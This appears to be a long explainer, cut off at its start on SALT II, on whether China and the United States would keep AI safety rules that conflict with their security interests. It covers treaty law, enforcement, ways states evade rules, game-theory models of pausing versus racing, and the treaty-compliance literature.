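# Whether China and the United States would obey AI safety rules that conflict with their security interests

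## AI safety rules, who could enforce them against a state, and how states get around them

AI safety rules are meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. They might cap the size of the models that developers train, require tests before a release, or keep a person in charge of a weapon. Most such rules address companies. But governments also build, buy and use AI, above all in their armed forces and intelligence services, where a safety rule can block something the state wants for its own protection. This problem is most acute for the United States and China, the two countries that build the leading frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time).

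Great-power leaders often treat AI as an arms race. They reason that a country that falls behind will soon lose its standing, and this reasoning intensifies the race and encourages less safe practices, according to McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments rejected calls to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told the broadcaster that the US government sees risks in AI but puts competition first when it thinks about China. She said the Chinese government views a slowdown as an American attempt to assert dominance.

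### Four kinds of rule

A treaty is a legally binding agreement between states. Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the basic rules for how treaties begin, operate and end, parties to a treaty in force are bound by it and must perform it in good faith (Article 26). They may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27). However, some provisions bind the United States toward other countries but create no rights or duties that US courts can enforce, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*. A president who broke such a provision would violate an obligation to the other parties, but no one could enforce the provision itself in a US court.

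Governments also make political commitments, which are public promises to each other that have no legal force. The United States told the UN's International Law Commission that it reserves words such as "shall" and "agree" for binding texts, and that the president can make non-binding commitments without approval from Congress. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding of this kind in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) quotes an interview in which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a looser version. In the sentence that appears in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that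 the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, with no mention of armed forces. The Congressional Research Service notes that political commitments can carry real moral and political weight, but because these two accounts differ, a government that wanted to escape this one could begin by disputing what it had promised.

Domestic law consists of a country's own statutes, regulations and executive orders. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers China's AI regulations the most extensive and detailed in the world. Developers must register their models and put them through tests, and other rules cover the labelling of AI-generated content and the design of companion chatbots. When Democrats in Congress wanted to delay a September 2026 recess to pass AI safeguards, House Speaker Mike Johnson objected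 that rushing would lose the race to China, CBS News reported. Domestic law can also restrain a government's own security services, but the government or the legislature can usually rewrite it.

Companies also set their own limits through contracts, terms of use and decisions about whom to serve. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, restrict access to their products in China, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Such limits affect a government only if it wants to use the company's products.

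Companies also make promises about how they will develop AI. Trump and the leaders of six US companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump called "morally binding". (His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, while researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all domains.) The signers wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who had negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government argued that neither word commits the signers to anything and that a government lawyer would have struck out both.

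### What enforcement means when no one stands above the parties

When a company breaks a safety law, an inspector can find the violation, a court can impose a fine, and officers can seize property if the company refuses to pay. Enforcing rules between states also requires detecting violations and responding to them, but the states have to do both themselves. Detection depends largely on verification, which means checking, through inspections or other evidence, that a state is doing what it agreed to do.

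Negotiators have often focused mostly on detecting violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation study, the American strategist Fred Iklé (1960) suggested that this might not be enough, because a government may accept the risk of discovery unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", he wrote that a state will still cheat if it believes it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Roberts (2001) reconsidered the article in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*.

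Iklé found most of the possible responses to a violation weak. International outrage fades quickly. Sanctions are hard to sustain, because the injured state often has other dealings with the violator that it does not want to endanger. Among military responses, he distinguished restorative measures, which bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, from punitive ones, which leave the violator worse off than that. Restorative measures deter poorly because a violator gains if it escapes notice and only returns to its starting point if it is caught. Punishment deters better, but the injured state has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

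By Roberts's count, the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures between the time Iklé wrote and 2001, many of them with inspectorates or standing commissions to handle disputes. Roberts also saw a difficulty that Iklé had not dwelt on, which is that a violation of a treaty with many members may threaten only a few of them, and the others have little reason to help punish it.

The International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between countries, cannot force the United States or China to obey its judgments. It hears a dispute only when a state brings it. Its judgments are final, and states obey them in most cases, according to UN News' *What is the International Court of Justice and why does it matter?* (2024). If the losing state refuses, the winner can turn only to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. *A Primer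 on the Relationship between the Security Council and the International Court of Justice* (Wiheba, 2024) points out that the Council may order measures to give effect to a judgment but has never done so.

Treaty law mostly leaves the injured party to respond on its own. If one party to a bilateral treaty commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* lets the other suspend or terminate the treaty. In a larger treaty, any innocent member may suspend its own performance if one member's breach radically changes every member's position, as a breach of a cap on frontier AI could well do. But suspension or termination only frees the injured state to do what it could have done without a treaty. The remedy is restorative in Iklé's sense and has the weakness he identified.

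### Five ways to escape a rule

A government that does not want to follow a rule can refuse to accept it, write an exemption into it, break it secretly, withdraw from it openly, or override it domestically.

The simplest way for a state to avoid a treaty's rules is not to join it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Article 34), although a rule can come to bind outsiders if it becomes customary law. McBride and Thierer's *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (2025) notes that China declined to sign even a non-binding blueprint on responsible military AI. A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join (Article 18).

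A state that wants the benefits of a treaty without all of its obligations can bargain for an exemption. A national security exemption places military, defence or intelligence activity outside the rule for every member. A state can also try to exclude or modify particular provisions for itself by making a reservation when it joins, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's purpose (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 19). Conduct covered by a valid exemption is lawful even if it is dangerous.

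Secret violation breaches Article 26 and has no such cover. It is a form of defection, which means breaking or leaving an agreement while others keep it. The violator keeps benefiting from the others' restraint until they discover the violation.

Open withdrawal from a treaty is usually lawful. Many arms control treaties let a party leave after giving notice, typically when it judges that its "supreme interests" are in danger. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Moscow in 2019. Once a lawful withdrawal takes effect, the state no longer has to comply with the treaty (Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, Article 70). If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least twelve months' notice (Article 56). A government that repudiates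 a treaty without any right to do so commits a material breach.

A government can override a domestic rule by repealing or suspending its own law, ignoring it, or using its legal and buying power to make a company drop a restriction. The country's constitution and statutes determine which of these actions are lawful. A legislature can normally repeal a law, but a government normally cannot lawfully defy a court order. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an act that is legal at home can still violate a treaty.

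Calling all five methods "cheating" would be inaccurate, because some of them break no rule. Compliance means behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whether or not the rule caused it, so a government with a broad exemption can comply fully while its army remains unrestricted. Counting only violations would therefore overstate how much the rule restrains states, and treating every withdrawal as a violation would make them look less compliant than they are. The remedies also differ. Inspectors may catch a hidden programme, but they have no violation to report when the treaty permits the activity. When a state announces its withdrawal, its rivals know about it but may not have time to react. When a government overrides its own law, its judges, legislators and voters are usually best placed to object, if they have the power.

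### Three expectations

Sceptics think that states will not keep limits on capabilities they consider vital. McBride and Thierer wrote that nations "cheat" on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is threatened. They argued that nuclear weapons inspectors had a clear target and looked for components that were scarce or hard to move, whereas AI inspectors would need deep access to models, data and proprietary code, which governments and companies would be very unlikely to grant. If America accepted limits, they argued, its rivals would catch up or pass it. The Associated Press quoted David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, making the same case on television in September 2026: "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

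The claim about cheating is broader than the history supports. Roberts found that arms control had secured a good deal of compliance from many states, but that some governments had signed intending to break their promises. The argument about access is narrower and harder to dismiss because it depends on what AI inspectors would have to see rather than on a general theory of how states behave.

Advocates of agreements answer that verified limits can serve both sides. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations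 used to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The limit is demanding, since the paper estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the permitted maximum. Owners could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips together only in monitored facilities. Inspections, intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers would help to expose secret projects. If anyone openly defied the rules, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the offending project.

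Scher and colleagues expect the two rivals to accept such limits because, they argue, a superintelligence beyond human control would endanger everyone, whoever built it. A government would accept limits for this reason only if it believed in the danger, and they concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They also concede that inspections could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its lead.

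Other advocates put less weight on shared fear. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposed a pact built on common warning signs and enforceable brakes, arguing that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects China to refuse any deal on the pace of AI that would leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States must be ready to use a threat he calls "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

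A middle view is that the two countries should pursue safety without a binding agreement for now and treat one as a bonus. Sheehan, who works at Carnegie, called this "AI safety in parallel" in July 2026. Each government would reduce the risks of its own AI, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security, and the most important decisions would be made within each country. They would use talks to exchange warnings about new threats and methods for testing models, such as tests of whether a model can help create new pathogens or evade human control. Some of that knowledge could also help a rival build stronger systems. Sheehan's rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary. He does not expect officials to believe each other's assurances, but he thinks that in a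 long technical conversation they can tell whether the other side has seriously studied a risk, which is useful evidence about what it might do.

Several other analysts have similarly modest expectations. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought this might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

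Safety in parallel largely avoids the enforcement problem because states make no commitments to each other that would need enforcing. It works best for precautions that a government would want even if its rival took none, such as keeping its own systems from escaping control. It helps much less when a precaution would slow one country and let the other pull ahead. Sheehan himself acknowledges that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

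## When breaking a safety rule pays a government

When a precaution would slow a country down, its government has to weigh the danger of skipping it against the danger of falling behind. The better choice depends partly on what the rival does. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, capture much of the disagreement between sceptics and advocates of AI agreements.

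### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two states have promised each other to stop building superintelligence, and each must now decide whether to stop or race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other stops, and would least like to stop while the other races. The table ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's rank first.

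| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both end up with 2, although they would have had 3 if they had kept their promises. Trust would not help, because a state certain that its rival had stopped would still gain by racing. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a high chance of discovery and a response that outweighs the gain from cheating.

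In the trust game, or stag hunt, each state would rather that both stop than win a dangerous race. The name "stag hunt" comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

| Trust game | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now does best to stop if B stops, but still does best to race if B races. The two stable outcomes are that both stop or both race, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. An agreement can hold without punishment if each state is sure enough that the other has stopped. A state with doubts may race out of fear, even if it would much prefer that both stop.

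Researchers have modelled the AI race both as a prisoner's dilemma, which fits McBride and Thierer's warning that rivals would overtake the United States if it held back, and as a trust game, which fits Scher and colleagues' claim that superintelligence would endanger everyone, whoever built it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces the formal work back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 article by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In that article's model, developers can choose any level of care along a continuous range, and competition pushes them to skimp on safety. Catastrophe becomes more likely when they know a lot about each other's progress. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman later argued that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing itself raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of AI.

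### A model of the choice between pausing and racing

Roussel and colleagues set out to find when each game applies. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Their model has two states and four quantities:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero when the two are level.
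- The winner's advantage, W, is how much a state gains over its rival by getting there first. It runs from 0, where losing a safe race costs nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, C, is how bad a loss of control would be for both states, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Unlike the 2016 model, this one lets C exceed 1, so a catastrophe can outweigh any victory.
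- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far luck rather than capability decides the race. The authors connect it with doubt about whether superintelligence can be built at all.

A state that pauses takes every precaution, so if it still wins, no catastrophe follows. Racing is faster, but a racing state's win has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe for everyone. If a state loses and there is no catastrophe, its payoff is 1 − W.

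The 15 percent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues based on surveys of AI researchers. Of the more than 2,700 researchers in one survey, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while typical estimates for extinction alone were around 5 percent. The 15 percent also sets how much speed a state gains by racing, so the model assumes that a riskier race is a faster one.

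In the model, a "pause" is a temporary halt, and one of the two states still wins in the end. A lasting ban like the one Scher and colleagues propose would also remove the prize, so the model's results do not apply directly to it.

The model has four possible outcomes, depending on the four quantities. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause ("Safe Harmony"). If neither does, both race ("Preemption"). The trust game lies between these cases, and in it both pausing and both racing are stable. The fourth outcome, "Subversion", arises only when one state is ahead. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up.

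### Two worked cases

The appendix of the paper gives a formula for the value of C at which a state changes its mind. Let L be the state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice, and let B be the boost from racing, which is 0.15 divided by σ. A state will keep to a pause that its rival is also keeping if

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^−B) × L − 1.

It will pause even though its rival is racing if

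C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

If the winner of a contest gets everything (W = 1) and luck plays a small part (σ = 0.1), B is 1.5. If the two states are level, each has a 50 percent chance of losing. The first formula then gives 1.59 and the second 8.86.

If C is below 1.59, each state gains by breaking a mutual pause, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing against a rival that has paused raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If C is 1, the expected payoff from racing is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57, compared with 0.50 for keeping the pause. If C is 4, racing yields about 0.20, so the state does better to keep the pause. Between 1.59 and 8.86, the two states are in a trust game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.86, each state would pause even if the other raced.

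Now suppose one state has a lead of 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The leader will always pause if the laggard does, and once C reaches 1.35 the leader will pause even if the laggard races. C must be much higher before the laggard will pause, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

| The state pauses if | Level rivals: either state | Clear lead: the leader | Clear lead: the laggard |
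|---|---|---|---|
| its rival pauses | C is at least 1.59 | C has any value | C is at least 3.56 |
| its rival races | C is at least 8.86 | C is at least 1.35 | C is at least 16.4 |

With this lead, both states race if C is below 1.35. Between 1.35 and 3.56, only the leader pauses. Above 3.56, both pause, and trust hardly matters because the leader would have paused anyway. The state that is behind is therefore more tempted to break a safety rule.

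A smaller prize makes a pause easier to keep. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the switching points for evenly matched rivals drop to 0.81 and 5.9. If W falls below about 0.39, neither rival gains by breaking a mutual pause, however mild a catastrophe would be. A pause is also easier to keep when luck matters more, because racing then adds less to the chance of winning. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the two switching points to 0.76 and 2.2.

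Roussel and colleagues offer no way to convert a lead in months into a capability gap, or to estimate C from a government's behaviour, so these thresholds are not measurements. They still show that the sceptics' conclusion needs a strong assumption. Between level rivals, racing is always the best choice only if losing control of a superintelligence would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If the catastrophe is human extinction, few people would put C that low. The harder problem between level rivals is the wide range of values of C for which each would stop if the other did, but does not trust the other to stop.

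### What the leaders say, and what they do

Trump's public statements imply a very high W. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins SI" wins (*‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*, Republic World). At a White House event the same month, he said the race would have only a winner and a loser and doubted that anyone could come second (*Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа*, in the Russian newspaper MK, 2026). In a CBS News interview broadcast on 8 November, he said he had told Xi the same thing in person (*Com derrota no Congresso, Trump aposta em diplomacia e exalta diálogo*, in the Brazilian newspaper JC, 2026). The JC article also reports his view that the risk of AI escaping control is much less real than people claim.

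He has rated that risk as low on other occasions too. In a September phone call with Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. By November he said he did not "mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States in "a deep second position". He has also suggested that winning the AI race would help to deal with the dangers, as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. If that were true, racing would be safer than falling behind.

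Xi describes a contest in which winning matters less. At the White House in September, he called for "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" with a winner and a loser, and for AI to stay under human control. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) cites a US official who saw these remarks as a sign of growing concern in China that neither government will be able to contain the technology. In July, Xi had said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

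What Trump and Xi say about AI is not good evidence of what they would give up, because each has other reasons to say it. China is behind, so it gains from any norm that slows the United States, whether or not it fears a catastrophe. Trump opposes regulation at home, and describing the race as all or nothing helps him argue against it. Their accounts of China's position also conflict. Just before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, yet Xi put managing AI first among the matters the two countries should discuss.

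Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers rent. American companies lose sales because of these controls, which suggests that Washington values its lead. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the government still lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. Washington would be unlikely to allow any sales of advanced chips to China if it thought second place meant ruin. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it wants to build its own chips. If he is right, Beijing is accepting a shortage of computing power now to be independent later, which suggests that it too takes the long-term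 race seriously.

There is less evidence about how much Beijing fears a loss of control. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Korea Times column by Bloomberg's Catherine Thorbecke, cites figures from the research group Concordia AI. China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, but only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the past year. The papers are evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, not of what the leadership would sacrifice. Thorbecke also notes that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise, which fits Leia Wang's view of how Beijing sees a slowdown.

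In the model, a country with a large lead loses little by pausing. Trump has said that the United States leads China "by a lot", although experts put the lead at a few months (Tuquero, 2026, *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*). If he were right, his refusal to slow down would imply that he sees little danger in racing. If the experts are right, the two countries are closer to level, and the same refusal could come from distrust of China.

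### Making second place less frightening

If fear of domination drives the laggard to race, the leader could try to reduce that fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it became able to. They mainly want to prevent a war that a frightened rival might start while it still had the chance, but they note that the same fear could also push other governments to develop AI more recklessly. In the race model, a believable promise lowers the W that the rival expects to face. In the case with a clear leader, halving W would lower the laggard's switching point for a mutual pause from 3.56 to 1.28.

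It is hard to make the promise believable. One method is to make a visible sacrifice, on the theory that only a sincere government would do so. Patell and Guest find that this mostly fails here, because an aggressive state would gain even more than a restrained one from keeping its rivals calm until it had overwhelming power. It would therefore make the same sacrifice and break its promise later.

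A public vow works differently, because the state faces a penalty only if it breaks the vow. That penalty is a damaged reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state that dominated the world might not care what other governments thought of it. Patell and Guest are more optimistic about having the United States place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise and recover if it kept it. The assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, which could be enormous. Future officials may also have different intentions from today's.

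A stronger approach is to remove the option, for instance by building AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or that refuse to do so no matter who asks. A rival that was certain of this would have no reason to fear those systems. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to be sure that no secret system existed without these limits, and a safe system might still help to build an unsafe successor.

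Patell and Guest are more hopeful about ordinary conditions, in which a rival doubts that total domination is possible or that the United States is on course to achieve it. Several partial assurances and regular diplomacy might then keep the rival from taking drastic steps. The same argument would apply if China took the lead. Trump's talk of winners and losers works against any such effort, because it gives Beijing reason to believe that second place will be as bad as it fears.

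### Objections to the model

The model treats each state as a single decision-maker, but governments are made up of people who want different things. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party seeking re-election may choose what helps it within four years over what serves the country in the long run. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump's advisers disagree about how much to regulate AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Much less is known about disagreements inside the Chinese leadership.

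The calculation arguably still applies to whoever holds the power to decide, with that person's values in place of the nation's. But those values can change at the next election or reshuffle. A pause that suits one president may not suit the next, and a rival that expects this has reason to hedge from the start.

The assumption that both sides see the same danger is more damaging. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and the same 15 percent risk, and they leave differing beliefs to future work. Suppose the two states are level, but one puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The second will race whatever happens. The first would have kept a mutual pause, but its C is well below the 8.86 needed for it to stop alone, so the less worried government's decision to race leads it to race too.

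A lower estimate of the risk has a similar effect. If a government thought racing carried a 5 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, but brought the same gain in speed, it would break a mutual pause unless C was at least 6.8.

The paper's answer is that governments are becoming more worried. It cites the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the safety institutes that several governments have set up since, and polls, including one in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was proven safe. This evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The American steps it lists date from the Biden administration, and in 2026 Trump dismissed the danger while the public worried about it. His softer line on guardrails after his party lost the midterm elections suggests that voters can change a president's position,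 though he has not said which safeguards he would accept.

People also disagree about the size of the prize. Those who expect a very high W are thinking of a decisive strategic advantage, the power to get one's way in every field indefinitely. One route to it would be self-improving AI. The Los Angeles Times described a belief among researchers that the first company to master this could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

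However, Patell and Guest cite several analysts who doubt that AI could deliver such an advantage. The winner would have to make itself safe from nuclear retaliation, which would require solving a series of hard technical problems at once. If it failed to solve even one, the loser would keep its deterrent and much of its independence, and W would be well below 1.

Those who doubt that the AI race is winner-takes-all have a good case, but they have to persuade governments as well as other researchers, because a state that wrongly believes it is in such a race will act accordingly. The dispute means that advocates of a pause can try to convince officials not only that AI is more dangerous than they think, but also that winning is worth less.

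The model also covers only one round, while real states deal with each other for decades. In a long relationship, the fear of losing future cooperation can lead a state to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma. That fear is weakest when the prize is largest, because a state may then expect to win so completely that it will no longer need anyone's cooperation.

Finally, the model includes only two choices, and most safety rules require much less than a halt. The first formula can describe a milder rule if the slowdown and the reduction in risk are treated separately. Suppose a precaution removed the whole 15 percent risk but slowed a government only a fifth as much as a pause would. Neither of two evenly matched rivals would then gain by dropping it, even if the winner took everything and however low a value they gave C. Real precautions rarely remove a whole risk with so little slowdown.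 But a government has far less reason to break a rule that barely slows it down, and its compliance with such a rule is weak evidence of what it would do under a demanding one.

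## Limits that major powers have kept, and how much those limits asked of them

Most scholars of treaty compliance think states keep most of their treaties most of the time. If this is also true of weapons treaties, it is evidence against the sceptics' claim that nations cheat when their security is at stake. But states choose which treaties to sign, and may choose ones that are easy to keep.

### Breaches as a management problem

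The best-known explanation of the good record comes from Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) did not claim to have proved that states usually comply, noting that no one had measured it and that a count would be hard to design. It is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

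They still thought it reasonable to assume that governments generally tend to comply. Officials are short of time, so they follow an existing rule unless something important has changed. Governments often negotiate for years and need not sign a treaty that doesn't suit them. Officials also tend to believe that they ought to obey the law, and anyone who proposes an open violation has to win over a reluctant bureaucracy.

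Chayes and Chayes argued that states that fail to comply with a treaty have seldom decided to cheat. Often the treaty is unclear. For example, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited US and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border. Some governments lack the money or skill to do what they promised. Four years after countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main chemicals it controls. Some obligations also take years to carry out.

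Chayes and Chayes accepted that one Soviet radar, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia and about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, was widely seen as a deliberate breach of the ABM Treaty. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes compared such tolerance to the way American police treat drivers who go slightly over the speed limit. A treaty can survive some violations if they do not threaten its central bargain.

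This approach became known as the managerial school. Its members prefer clearer rules, technical help and consultation to sanctions, which they consider costly and hard to organise. But the Krasnoyarsk case also involved pressure, because the United States made progress on future arms control depend on settling the dispute.

### The enforcement school's reply

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted that compliance was generally good and that states had achieved it with little enforcement, but not that enforcement was therefore unimportant.

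They illustrated the mistake with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She goes to concerts there and in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. She decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

Governments also rarely spend years on a treaty that they expect members to break repeatedly, so most existing treaties are ones that members can follow without much enforcement. High compliance with these treaties cannot show what would happen under a more demanding one. In a later review of the research, the political scientist Beth Simmons wrote that methods for correcting this selection problem exist but are highly imperfect.

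To judge fairly how well states comply with treaties, we need to know how difficult each treaty was to keep. Downs and colleagues called this depth, meaning how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway. A ban on something that nobody planned to do has no depth, however sweeping it sounds. Since no one can observe what a state would have done without the treaty, they suggested using its behaviour when it signed, or the trend over the preceding years, as a rough guide.

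### Why deeper rules need more punishment

Downs and colleagues used trade to show how depth and enforcement are connected. Suppose two countries each charge a 100 percent tariff on the other's goods and are considering a treaty to lower both tariffs by the same amount. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which cheating means keeping one's own tariff high while the other country cuts its tariff. Unlike the AI race in Roussel and colleagues' model, this game has many rounds, so a country can punish a cheat by temporarily restoring its own high tariff.

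The treaty can hold if a country gains no more by cheating once than it loses during the punishment. Future losses count for less than present gains. With a discount factor of 0.95, a loss one period from now counts for 95 percent as much as the same loss today, and a loss two periods from now for about 90 percent. Let G be the one-time gain from cheating and L the loss in each period of punishment. Punishment lasting n periods is enough to deter cheating if

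G ≤ L × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ).

The sum in brackets is about 1.85 for two periods of punishment and 19 for permanent punishment. A country that can gain more than 19 times L by cheating will therefore cheat, even if the other country would never cooperate again.

Deeper tariff cuts raise both the gain from cheating and the loss from being punished for it, but the gain rises faster. In the formula that Downs and colleagues give in their appendix, doubling the cut quadruples the gain. Two periods of punishment are enough to enforce a 5 percent cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment can't enforce a cut of more than 37.19 percent. A deeper cut might benefit both countries, but neither could rely on the other to keep to it.

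The exact figures depend on the payoffs Downs and colleagues assumed, and tariffs are much easier to observe than weapons programmes. The link between depth and punishment is more general, but it applies only where states are tempted to cheat on a partner that complies. In a trust game, states need reassurance more than the threat of punishment to keep a deep rule. Downs and colleagues conceded that their argument would fail if few important treaties involved prisoner's dilemmas.

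The history of other treaties gives them some support. Members of the managerial school often cite the rules against oil pollution at sea. Until 1978, tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit of oil. Compliance became almost perfect after a new agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. The tanks were easy to check, which fits the managerial view. But ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

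The nuclear treaties signed as the Cold War ended are harder for the enforcement school to explain. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty required large cuts, and neither provided for punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so its old plans were a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This is reasonable, but it also shows how easily people can call a treaty shallow after states have kept it. It would be fairer to judge a treaty by what governments planned and believed at the time.

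### SALT II, a treaty that both sides observed without ratifying

Declassified records make such a test possible for SALT II, a 1979 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate not to consider it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and it never entered into force, so neither government was legally bound by it. Both still pledged to follow its terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*.

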